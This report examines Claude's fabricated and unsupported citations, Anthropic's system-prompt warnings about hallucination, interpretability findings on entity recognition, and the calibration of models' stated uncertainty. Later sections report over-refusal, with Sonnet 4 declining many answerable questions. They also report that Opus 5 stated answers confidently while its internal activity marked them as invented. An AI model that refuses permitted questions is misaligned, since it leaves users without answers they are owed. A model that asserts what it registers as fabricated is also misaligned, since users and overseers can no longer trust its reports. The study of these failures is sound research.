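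In a second test, with expert questions from 32 fields, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61,407 links didn't work. The rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include links to pages that had gone offline.

This kind of error is easy to fix. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a small program for testing links and let it correct its answers, broken links fell from 4.9% to 0.8% on a sample of the questions.

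### Wrong details despite search

Search doesn't guarantee a correct reference even when the user already knows the paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models by giving them the title and first author of 931 papers and asking for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Anthropic's search tool for 99.9% of the papers, but only 53.0% of its entries were correct in every field.

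The share was 68.2% for famous papers, 49.0% for little-cited ones and 28.8% for papers from 2025 and 2026. If Claude had copied each record from the web, fame should have made little difference. The researchers infer that models still rely on memory even when they can search. Good records of new and obscure papers may also be harder to find, which could explain some or all of the gap.

Few of these errors were fabrications. Across the three models, only 1.8% of fields contained an invented value. Claude's most common error was leaving a field out, which happened in 13.8% of cases. When the models revised their entries against records from bibliographic databases, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3% for the three models together. A database record is better than a search result here because the model can copy the whole entry.

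### Links that don't support the claim

A deep-research tool runs many searches and writes a long report with links. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues built such a tool around each of 14 models and gave them research questions from a set of 130. For every cited sentence, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two, and the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand.

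| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate of the 14 models, but the pages it cited still failed to support its claims nearly a quarter of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, the figure was nearly half. A reader who checked only whether the links opened would have found almost no problems.

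The real rate of unsupported citations may be lower than reported. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. Both choices make the models look worse, though they apply to every model.

More searching made the problem worse. When Opus 4.6 could make only two tool calls, the pages it cited supported 80% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 58%. For GPT-5.4, support fell from 79% to 17%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the models were apparently mixing up facts from the many pages they had read.

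Other tests of such tools give similar figures. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80%, depending on the system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through three open-source tools, in which several models exchange information before the final report. In the two tools with stronger models, the main problem shifted from false statements in the shallower stages to citation errors by the coordinating model. In the tool with a smaller model, false statements appeared at every stage. Targeted fixes raised the share of supported claims by only about 5 percentage points.

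### Anthropic's Citations feature

In January 2025, while both 2024 warnings were still in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt, Anthropic released an API feature called Citations. A developer supplies documents, and Claude's answer includes references to them. Onweller and colleagues describe these as structured references that point to exact characters in the source. If Claude answers a question about a guild's account book, the reference might point to characters 1,204 to 1,310 of that document. The developer's program can then display the passage beside the claim.

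With this design, the user knows the source exists because the developer provided it. The user can also check the claim faster, by reading a sentence or two instead of a whole web page. But the passage might not support the claim, and the document itself might be wrong. The feature also can't help someone who wants Claude to suggest papers that nobody has supplied, which was the situation the 2024 citation warning addressed.

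### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in print. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports an earlier audit by Topaz's group, published in *The Lancet*. In 2023, about one biomedical paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

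Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that the group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references it tried to verify. He also describes another audit, of 111 million references from preprint servers and PubMed Central, that put the number of hallucinated citations in 2025 alone at 146,932. The two totals are so far apart that they must partly reflect different methods.

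*GhostCite* examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 references as suspicious, and a team of 16 spent about a month checking them by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid. Of those, 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

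Not all of these came from AI, since the rate was already at least 0.76% before ChatGPT existed. People also copy each other's mistakes. Sixteen papers cited a machine-learning method called AugMix under the same wrong title, an error the researchers traced to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

Checking software makes mistakes too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The revised version corrects that claim and warns that faults in an audit's method can look like faults in the literature. The made-up references it did confirm combined parts of real ones.

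These counts don't measure how often any model invents references. In the *Lancet* audit, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, while the models tested by Topaz and colleagues fabricated more than half. Both figures can be true because people wrote most published references themselves, and some authors check what a model gives them. To calculate a rate for Claude, one would need to know how many references Claude suggested to all authors, including those they deleted, and nobody has that number.

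The fabrications are also unevenly spread. One paper on urinary surgery had 18 invented references out of 30. Auditors cannot easily trace a fabricated reference to the model that produced it. When Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models the published passages that had contained fabricated references, the models usually invented different ones.

### What rates the audits support for Claude

The table gives Claude's results without search. "Fabricated" means the auditors found no matching work, except in the first row, where it also includes badly wrong references.

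| Claude model | Audit | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, in the app | Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista | 64% |
| Haiku 3.5 | Naser | 19% with loose matching, 49% with strict |
| Sonnet 4 | *GhostCite* | 22% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Naser | 23% with loose matching, 57% with strict |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Topaz and colleagues | 13% |
| Opus 4.6 | Topaz and colleagues | 13–22% |
| Opus 4.8 | Topaz and colleagues | 10% of responses, 21% of answers |

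For the models that had the citation warning, the evidence supports a rate of false references between about one in five and nearly two in three. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, and its upper end is based on 50 references. But even at the lower end, a list of ten references would contain about two false ones, which is enough to justify telling users to check.

For the larger models of 2025 and 2026, the rates range from about 10% to 22%. Claude probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from these audits because their tasks differed. Only Naser's audit compares two generations under the same conditions, and the newer Haiku did worse in it. The newest model in the table is Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced, so there is no comparable rate for Opus 5 or Fable 5.2.

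With web search, about 3% of the links from Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 appeared to be invented. For the five newer Claude models that Onweller and colleagues tested, the cited page did not support 23% to 48% of claims.

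## What the model's internals show about recognising the unknown

A warning can make Claude doubt the facts it invents, but not the ones it remembers, only if something inside Claude differs between the two cases. Researchers can look for this difference directly because they can read and alter the numbers a network computes while it processes a question.

In 2022, before Anthropic released Claude, Kadavath and colleagues at the company trained language models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without showing them a proposed answer. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of questions but less well calibrated on new kinds. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, describe the overall finding as broadly calibrated uncertainty about the models' own knowledge. The 2022 study didn't show where in the network this information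 is, or whether an ordinary chatbot uses it when deciding whether to answer.

### How Claude Haiku 3.5 declines or answers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced part of that decision in Claude Haiku 3.5, whose text-only prompt contained both warnings. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given question, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself.

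Researchers first tested Haiku on a fictitious person, Michael Batkin. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, Haiku continued with pickleball, the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. When asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format itself activates, so Haiku declines by default. A group of "unknown name" features, which seem to become active whenever a name appears, strengthens this default. Michael Jordan's name overrides it by activating features specific to him. Those features activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups. Other features, for basketball and for naming a sport, supply the answer. Haiku therefore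 decides whether to answer partly separately from choosing the answer, and either computation can go wrong without the other.

The table shows how Haiku was likely to begin its reply when the researchers changed one group of features at a time.

| Person | Change | Likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | A refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" strengthened | "Chess" (51%), a refusal (9%) |
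| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" suppressed | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" strengthened | A refusal (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" suppressed | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" strengthened | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most of these results fit the graph, but the last one doesn't, because Haiku should have become more likely to decline. The researchers also had to change the features by factors of 5 to 20, far beyond their activity on the original questions. They take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

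### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

The study's example of a natural hallucination is a citation. The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't work on. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku apologised and wrote that it couldn't confidently name a paper without verifying it.

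For Batson, the "known answer" features were inactive and the "can't answer" features were active, as with Batkin. The researchers then activated the "known answer" features at increasing strengths. At five times the reference strength, Haiku described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still gave no title. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", supposedly about ethical decisions in business.

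Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised his name, and that this recognition suppressed the default refusal even though Haiku didn't know the answer. Haiku then made a reasonable guess, pairing a deep-learning researcher with a well-known deep-learning paper. When the researchers suppressed the recognition features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. This is good evidence that recognition helped cause the error, at least in this example.

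Haiku may have had more information about Karpathy's papers than this explanation implies. In one answer reproduced in the paper, it goes on to acknowledge that the ImageNet paper's main authors were other people, then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Haiku apparently could have given a correct title, but it gave a wrong one first. An internal signal that it had information about his papers could therefore have been accurate and still failed to prevent the mistake.

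The paper exists, so the citation had wrong details rather than being fabricated. The obscure-fact warning would not have applied, since neither Karpathy nor the ImageNet paper is obscure, and neither would the Sonnet 3.7 rule against naming works on niche topics. The 2024 citation warning would have applied because it covered every citation. But a user who followed it by searching for the title would have found a real paper and noticed the error only by reading the list of authors.

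The same study also examined how Haiku completes a reference. The researchers gave it text ending with a citation to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and the first digit of the year. Haiku assigned 98.6% probability to 1995, which was correct. Some of the active features represented journals founded around 1960, and others represented adding 36. A journal that published its first volume in 1960 and one volume a year after that would reach volume 36 in 1995. When the researchers replaced a feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the most likely year became 1998.

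Haiku could presumably do the same sum for an article that doesn't exist, so a volume number that matches the year is weak evidence that the model has memorised the article.

These case studies can't establish how many of Claude's false citations come from familiar names. The researchers report that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Their graphs also leave out how the network chooses which earlier words to draw information from, so they may miss part of what causes an answer.

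### Known and unknown entities in other models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features in Google's open model Gemma 2, which they described in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features separated the two groups across all four types. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

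Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, but they also affected refusals in the chat version, so later training had apparently adapted an existing recognition mechanism to control refusals. The results were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

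A warning needs a different signal, one that separates right answers from wrong ones after the model has decided to answer. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for this signal, excluding questions the model refused. Their best feature was usually active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A warning based on it would still miss many errors and flag many correct answers.

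Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare one. For example, they asked for the genre of the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, then for the genre of "BFP4F". The fact is the same in both questions, and it appears on the same number of web pages. Yet Gemma was about 11 percentage points more accurate with the common names, which also activated the known-entity feature more strongly. The feature's activation therefore depends partly on the name used in the question, not only on how often the fact appears online.

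A model can also recognise a name but have the wrong fact about it. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Gemma, working in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering Gemma's entity features still has an effect in this case.

### Models often don't act on the signal

A model can make up an answer even when its internal activity indicates that it doesn't know the real one. Galeone and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated the two groups perfectly. Another measure of that activity separated common real entities from obscure ones almost as well, with a score of 0.993. But without intervention, the model fabricated answers about 70% of the time on a set of 100 invented entities.

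The researchers then tried to use the detection signals to prevent fabrication. Pushing the model's activity along one of them reduced fabrication to about 40%, but pushing it along another, which detected invented entities just as well, made the model refuse less often. Detecting an invented entity and declining to answer seem to depend on largely different patterns of activity. The perfect detection score probably overstates how well detection would work for ordinary obscure facts, since many of the invented names, such as Norlandia, look made up.

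Che and Li raise a more general problem with experiments that strengthen a feature. They repeated the test of Ferrando's unknown-entity feature and got a similar result, with Gemma abstaining on 79% of questions under strong steering, up from 33%. But when they set the feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions, abstention rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The feature can control abstention when strengthened enough, but it seems to contribute little in normal use.

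This criticism may also apply to Haiku, because the interventions on it were also large. It affects the claim that particular features drive refusals more than the claim that a recognition signal exists. In Llama, Che and Li tested a broader measure of familiarity that didn't rely on a single feature. Copying its value from questions about unknown entities into questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Removing it eliminated only 7% of that difference, which would make sense if Llama stores the same information in several places.

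*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern common to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier parts of the network build up a preference for answering, and later parts shift it back towards abstaining, often too weakly. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of questions that had no available answer. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 points more often than the models' own preferences did, so the networks contained useful information that those preferences did not fully reflect. Most of the unanswerable questions lacked an answer for reasons other than rarity, such as a missing document, so the 27% isn't an estimate for obscure facts.

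Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested obscure facts more directly. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. It got about two thirds of the 153 obscure questions wrong and didn't refuse any of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model apparently had no usable cue for obscurity like the one it had for recency.

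Kazei also checked whether the model's internal activity predicted correct answers better than the question alone did. A question's length, subject and wording already indicate how hard it is, so a classifier can appear to detect the model's self-knowledge when it is only detecting these features of the question. In Qwen, adding the internal activity improved predictions by at most about 3 points on Kazei's own questions, and by roughly 4 and 10 points on two public tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement on the same two tests was 21 to 25 points.

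Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but incorrectly. This might explain the difference, although the models also differ in other ways. If so, training can improve the signal, and results from one company's small models may be a poor guide to Claude.

### From a familiar name to a warning about rarity

Anthropic's prompts asked Claude to judge whether information appeared online more than "once or twice", while the signal found in Haiku seems to respond mainly to whether a name or topic is familiar. These two tests usually give the same result. For example, an obscure clockmaker's name is unfamiliar, and few websites give the date of his death. The results differ when a user asks for a rare fact about a famous person, such as what the clockmaker John Harrison paid an apprentice. Claude would be more likely to answer because Harrison's name is familiar,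 though the information might be on one web page or none.

Requests for references have the same problem. A user typically names a broad field or a well-known researcher, and Claude can recognise either without remembering any particular paper. The cardiology request in the 2025 chatbot audit was an example. Anthropic avoided this problem in 2024 by requiring the citation warning every time. The Sonnet 3.7 rule depended more on familiarity because it required Claude to recognise a niche topic.

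It remains uncertain how closely familiarity tracks how often something appears online. Ferrando's group sorted entities by the model's accuracy, and Galeone's group sorted them mainly by whether they existed, but neither sorted them by how many web pages mention them. Galeone's group includes the capital of Nauru among its examples of obscure facts, though it appears on far more than two websites.

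These experiments also mostly concern whether a model declines at the start of its reply. The 2024 warnings had Claude answer first and then add a reminder, and the Haiku questions printed in the study don't include those instructions. Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features less than Jordan's did, and Claude could in principle have treated a weak signal like that as a reason to add a reminder. But the study didn't test whether Haiku could use that difference when writing a warning.

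A written warning may not reflect the signal accurately. Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit in parallel. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. A reminder that Claude "may hallucinate" could likewise come from instructions and examples of when to include such a reminder, with little connection to the features that made Claude answer.

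Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku may be guessing what it is likely to know from the names in a question, and they don't claim that it has a deep awareness of its own knowledge. They expect more advanced models to have more sophisticated mechanisms, so the Claude models of late 2026 may rely less on familiar names than Haiku did.

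## Whether Claude's warnings track its errors

A user sees only Claude's words, not the internal activity that may indicate what it knows. A blog post by the vendor PromptLayer, *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025), lists the Opus 3 warning under "calibrated caveats" and presents it as a narrower warning that followed fixes to hallucination. The dates don't support this, since the Opus 3 warning is in the archive's oldest set of prompts and the broadest warning came seven months later.

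The word "calibrated" doesn't fit well either. Suppose a user asks when a clockmaker died, and Claude answers "1871" and adds that it may hallucinate. Claude adds the reminder because the prompt calls for one when the subject is very obscure. If the user asked how sure it was of 1871, Claude might reply "60%". Over many such questions, its dates might be right 25% of the time.

Calibration compares the 60% with the 25%. The reminder contains no number, and Claude didn't derive it from the 60%, so strictly speaking it can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. It can still discriminate if errors are more common in answers with the reminder than in those without it.

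### The same references under three policies

In a hypothetical case, users' requests would lead Claude to name 100 references to well-known works, 3 of them fabricated, and 100 to niche works, 40 of them fabricated.

| Policy | Closest Claude prompt | References named | Flagged | Fabricated, flagged | Fabricated, not flagged | Real references lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn on every reference | Sonnet 3.5 | 200 | 200 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
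| Warn on niche works | Opus 3 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Name no niche works | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 60 |

If Claude warns on every reference, it flags all 43 fabrications, but a flagged reference is no more likely to be fabricated than one picked at random (21.5%). Even an accurate note that about one in five references may not exist wouldn't help a reader decide which ten to check first.

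If Claude warns only on niche works, a flagged reference is fabricated 40% of the time and an unflagged one 3% of the time. A user who checks only the flagged references does half the checking and misses three fabrications. Within the niche half, though, the warning still doesn't separate the 40 false references from the 60 real ones. Opus 3's warning also fits this case only loosely, because Anthropic wrote it for precise information in general, and most niche papers appear online more than "once or twice".

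Under the Sonnet 3.7 rule, users see only three fabrications but lose 60 real references. If users ignored warnings completely, the rule would be worthwhile whenever an invented reference does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a real one does good (60/40). If they checked every flagged reference, the rule would leave them worse off, because they could have kept the 60 real ones. The tradeoff also worsens as the model improves. With 10 fabrications among the niche works instead of 40, Claude would withhold nine real references for every false one.

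### How well models put their uncertainty into words

A warning could do better than any of these policies if it varied with Claude's confidence in each reference. That requires a model to report its confidence usefully, which researchers have worked on for years. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes early work by Lin and colleagues, who in 2022 fine-tuned GPT-3 to attach a probability such as "61%" to its answers, mainly on maths questions. In 2023, Tian and colleagues simply asked chatbots, including an early Claude, for a probability. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities of generating those answers.

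Later results were less encouraging. The survey cites one study suggesting that models' expressions of confidence mostly imitate how people write in the training data. Another study it cites found that these expressions were overconfident, and that no single way of prompting fixed this across models and tests. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) adds that stated confidences tend to fall in a narrow range. If a model reports 85% or 90% for nearly everything, the user can't easily tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

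In 2024, Yona and colleagues had asked whether a model's wording matches its own uncertainty, whatever the truth of the matter. Liu and colleagues used this measure on 16 models. For each claim $A_n$ in an answer, a second model rates how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1. To estimate the first model's confidence, the researchers have it answer the question 20 more times and count how often the new answers support the claim. The score for an answer with $N$ claims is

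$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Suppose a model writes, without hedging, that a man was an English clockmaker and that he died in 1871. In 20 new answers, it calls him a clockmaker 19 times but gives 1871 only 6 times. Its confidence is 0.95 for the first claim and 0.30 for the second, and the score is 1 − (0.05 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.63. If the model instead writes that he "possibly" died in 1871, and the judge rates that wording at 0.4, the score rises to about 0.93.

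A general reminder at the end of the answer helps much less, because it casts doubt on the sound claim as well as the shaky one. If readers lowered their confidence in both claims to 0.6, the score would be about 0.68.

The 16 models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a range of open models, but not Claude. They answered ten sets of questions. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Their answers often sounded almost completely sure, even when repeated answers to the same question disagreed.

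The scoring gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. A model that hedged every claim to exactly 0.5 would get 0.75, higher than the average score of any of the 16 models, even with its best prompt. Uniform hedging can therefore score well even though it doesn't distinguish between claims. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative. For 14 of the 16 models it was between −0.22 and 0.23, so a model sounded hardly any less decisive on tests where it was less confident.

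### Asking a model to hedge or decline

*I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that a system prompt can substantially change how often a model abstains, without retraining. But it is harder to make a model hedge where it is likely to be wrong than to make it hedge more often.

Liu and colleagues tried four short instructions, including a plain request to express uncertainty and a request to express it as a person would. All four helped about equally. With the best instruction for each test, average scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers then added 12 more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, a persona or a promised reward. The better ones raised a model's average by up to 0.08, but none worked in every case.

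Their own method did better. In it, one model writes instructions that ask another to reflect on how sure it is and to express that confidence in its wording. This raised scores by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a simple instruction 83% of the time.

On PopQA, the test of rare facts, two existing techniques for making confidence match accuracy lowered GPT-4o mini's score for how well its wording matches its confidence, from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Making a model's confidence more accurate can apparently make its wording a worse guide to that confidence.

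*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-item test in which instructing models to abstain when evidence was missing reduced hallucination to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still hallucinated on 6% of items.

*CLEAR* (2026) reports less reassuring results. It tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that adding "I don't know" to the options changed their behaviour in "inconsistent and frequently illogical" ways. Most of the models were better at abstaining when they reasoned step by step first.

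Anthropic's citation warning only required Claude to notice that it had named a paper and add a sentence, so Claude probably complied more reliably than a model asked to hedge each claim separately. The obscure-fact warning required Claude to judge how rare the information was, which leaves more room for error.

Long chats may have weakened both warnings. In the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts of 2025, Anthropic says that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and provides for reminders. If the older models had the same problem, a user who asked for references an hour into a chat might have received no warning.

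### Too cautious on some questions, too confident on others

Anthropic advises developers to let Claude say "I don't know". Qu reports in *Three Hidden Instructions That Stop Claude from Hallucinating* that people who came across this advice asked why it wasn't the default. One reason may be that Claude already often declined to answer without this permission.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a sound description of the subject 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Nearly all of that difference came from Llama declining more often.

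*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave models the documents they needed, so it didn't test memory. Sonnet 4 noticed every case in which the documents contradicted each other, and correctly abstained. But it also declined most often when a valid answer was available, at an average rate of 25.9%, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 21.3%. This suggests that Sonnet 4 was also too cautious on many questions it could have answered.

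*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer also tells the user where they could find the answer. The 2026 prompts come closer to this by having Claude point to web search.

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The summary doesn't give a count.

Anthropic also looked for mismatches between Opus 5's output and its internal activity, using a tool that translates the activity into short descriptions. One recurring pattern was "fabrication awareness", in which the model's activity represented facts as invented while the model was producing them. If this is right, the model had the information it needed to warn about some of its confident falsehoods but didn't use it. However, most of the evidence came from an early version of the model and from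 transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the tool's descriptions could be wrong. The finding does fit signs in smaller models that the internal signal and the behaviour can fail to match.

Yet Opus 5 scored almost full marks on Anthropic's test of overconfidence. In the test, a colleague gives Claude a command for an unfamiliar program that wouldn't work, and Claude should read the documentation before running anything similar. The test doesn't involve recalling dates, so a model can learn this habit thoroughly and still state a doubtful date as fact.

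Opus 5 also hedges constantly about itself. In interviews about its circumstances, it cautioned in 96.9% of responses that its own reports were unreliable. The caution may be true every time, but at that frequency, like the 2024 citation warning, it barely helps readers tell which responses to doubt.

This matters for the rule in the November 2026 prompt that Claude should speak up when it is "not certain" of something it recalls. Suppose Claude flagged 35 of the 43 fabrications and 15 of the 157 real references among the 200. Then 70% of its 50 flags would be correct. If its doubts were unrelated to the truth, 50 flags would catch only about 11 fabrications. So the new rule can be much better than the old ones, but only to the extent that Claude expresses doubt where it is wrong. Anthropic's findings on Opus 5 give some reason to worry about whether it does.

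### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that compares Claude's answers with and without either of the 2024 warnings, or that compares the error rates of answers that carried a warning and answers that didn't. A researcher could easily have put the same 1,000 questions to Sonnet 3.5 through the API with and without the published warnings, graded the answers, and counted how many right and wrong ones came with a warning.

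*Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (Breunig, 2025) reports a quick check of another instruction that Anthropic removed. After the advice on counting letters was gone from the prompt, Claude 4 correctly answered a question about the number of Rs in "strawberry". One question can show that a model is able to answer a well-known trick question, but measuring a hallucination rate takes hundreds.

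The closest thing to a field test of the citation warning is a single conversation from January 2025, which Lloyd (2025) describes in *CompBio 029*. He asked the free version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a paragraph, with references, on recent advances in synthetic gene circuits for plants, a subject he knows well. Claude fabricated every reference. It did add a warning, so the instruction had some effect, but the warning didn't mention that Claude lacked search or use the word "hallucinate".

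Claude also added advice that the prompt didn't ask for, which was to check the references, "particularly those from 2024", because its knowledge ended in April of that year. Five of the six fabricated references were dated earlier, so a user who checked only the one from 2024 would have trusted the other five. Recency may be an easier cue for a model than obscurity, as it was for the small Qwen model that refused only questions about events after its cutoff. One conversation can't establish how often this happened, but it shows that a more specific warning can be worse than a general one.

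### The standard in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on the character and values it wants Claude to have, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The published prompts for new models had dropped the 2024 warnings long before then, so the document provides a standard for assessing those warnings rather than a rule that Anthropic was breaking.

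The quoted clause describes what Liu and colleagues measured, which is agreement between wording and confidence. Claude could satisfy the clause and still mislead people if it sincerely reported 90% confidence in dates that are usually wrong. The request for calibrated uncertainty covers that case. When Opus 5 answered confidently about things it was unsure of, it violated the quoted clause whether or not the answers were correct.

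The words "or less" count against blanket warnings. If Claude mentions *On the Origin of Species* and adds that it may have hallucinated the citation, it conveys far less confidence in the book's existence than it should.

Other parts of the constitution give more support to such a rule. Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidelines because the company sees patterns across many conversations that a single one may not reveal. It expects some of these guidelines to help Claude "calibrate its responses in specialized domains". Invented references are a good example of such a pattern, because Claude rarely finds out within one chat that a user looked for the article and couldn't find it.

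### Was the rule a good one?

The citation warning took only one sentence in the prompt and one in the reply, and it accurately disclosed a real weakness. A better argument for it than brevity is that if Claude couldn't tell its good references from its bad ones, the calibrated response was to express the same doubt about all of them. Singling some out would have implied knowledge Claude didn't have, which is what went wrong in Lloyd's conversation.

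Models usually invent more references on niche subjects, so Anthropic had some basis for identifying which citations were more likely to be invented, and it could have left famous works out of the warning.

The other objection is that Anthropic wrote the warning, and it didn't change with what Claude got right or wrong. Anthropic gave Haiku 3.5 nearly the same text as Sonnet 3.5, though there is no reason to think the two models invented references equally often. If Sonnet's rate had halved overnight, its users would have read the same warning the next day. The warning reflected Anthropic's reasonable opinion of its model, not Claude's uncertainty about a particular reference.

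The obscure-fact warning came somewhat closer to tracking Claude's errors, because Claude had to judge how obscure the subject of each question was, and obscurity is related to error. But Claude was still judging the subject rather than its own answer, so under the rule it would warn even if it was confident and correct about an obscure clockmaker, and would not warn if it was guessing about a famous one.

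### Why a warning doesn't reveal a rate

The citation warning is good evidence that somebody noticed the fault, and it is tempting to infer that the fault was common.

The warning doesn't show that Claude often fabricates references. Suppose Anthropic's testers read 500 answers with references and add a warning if they find even one fabrication. If 1% of such answers contain a fabrication, the testers have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If 40% do, they are practically certain to find one. The warning is therefore hardly better evidence for a 40% rate than for a 1% rate. It does count against very low rates, because if one answer in 10,000 contained a fabrication, the testers would add the warning only about 5% of the time.

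Real decisions are less mechanical, and Anthropic may have required more than one bad example before adding the warning. A stricter threshold would make the warning stronger evidence of a high error rate, but Anthropic hasn't published any threshold.

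## Whether readers check after a warning

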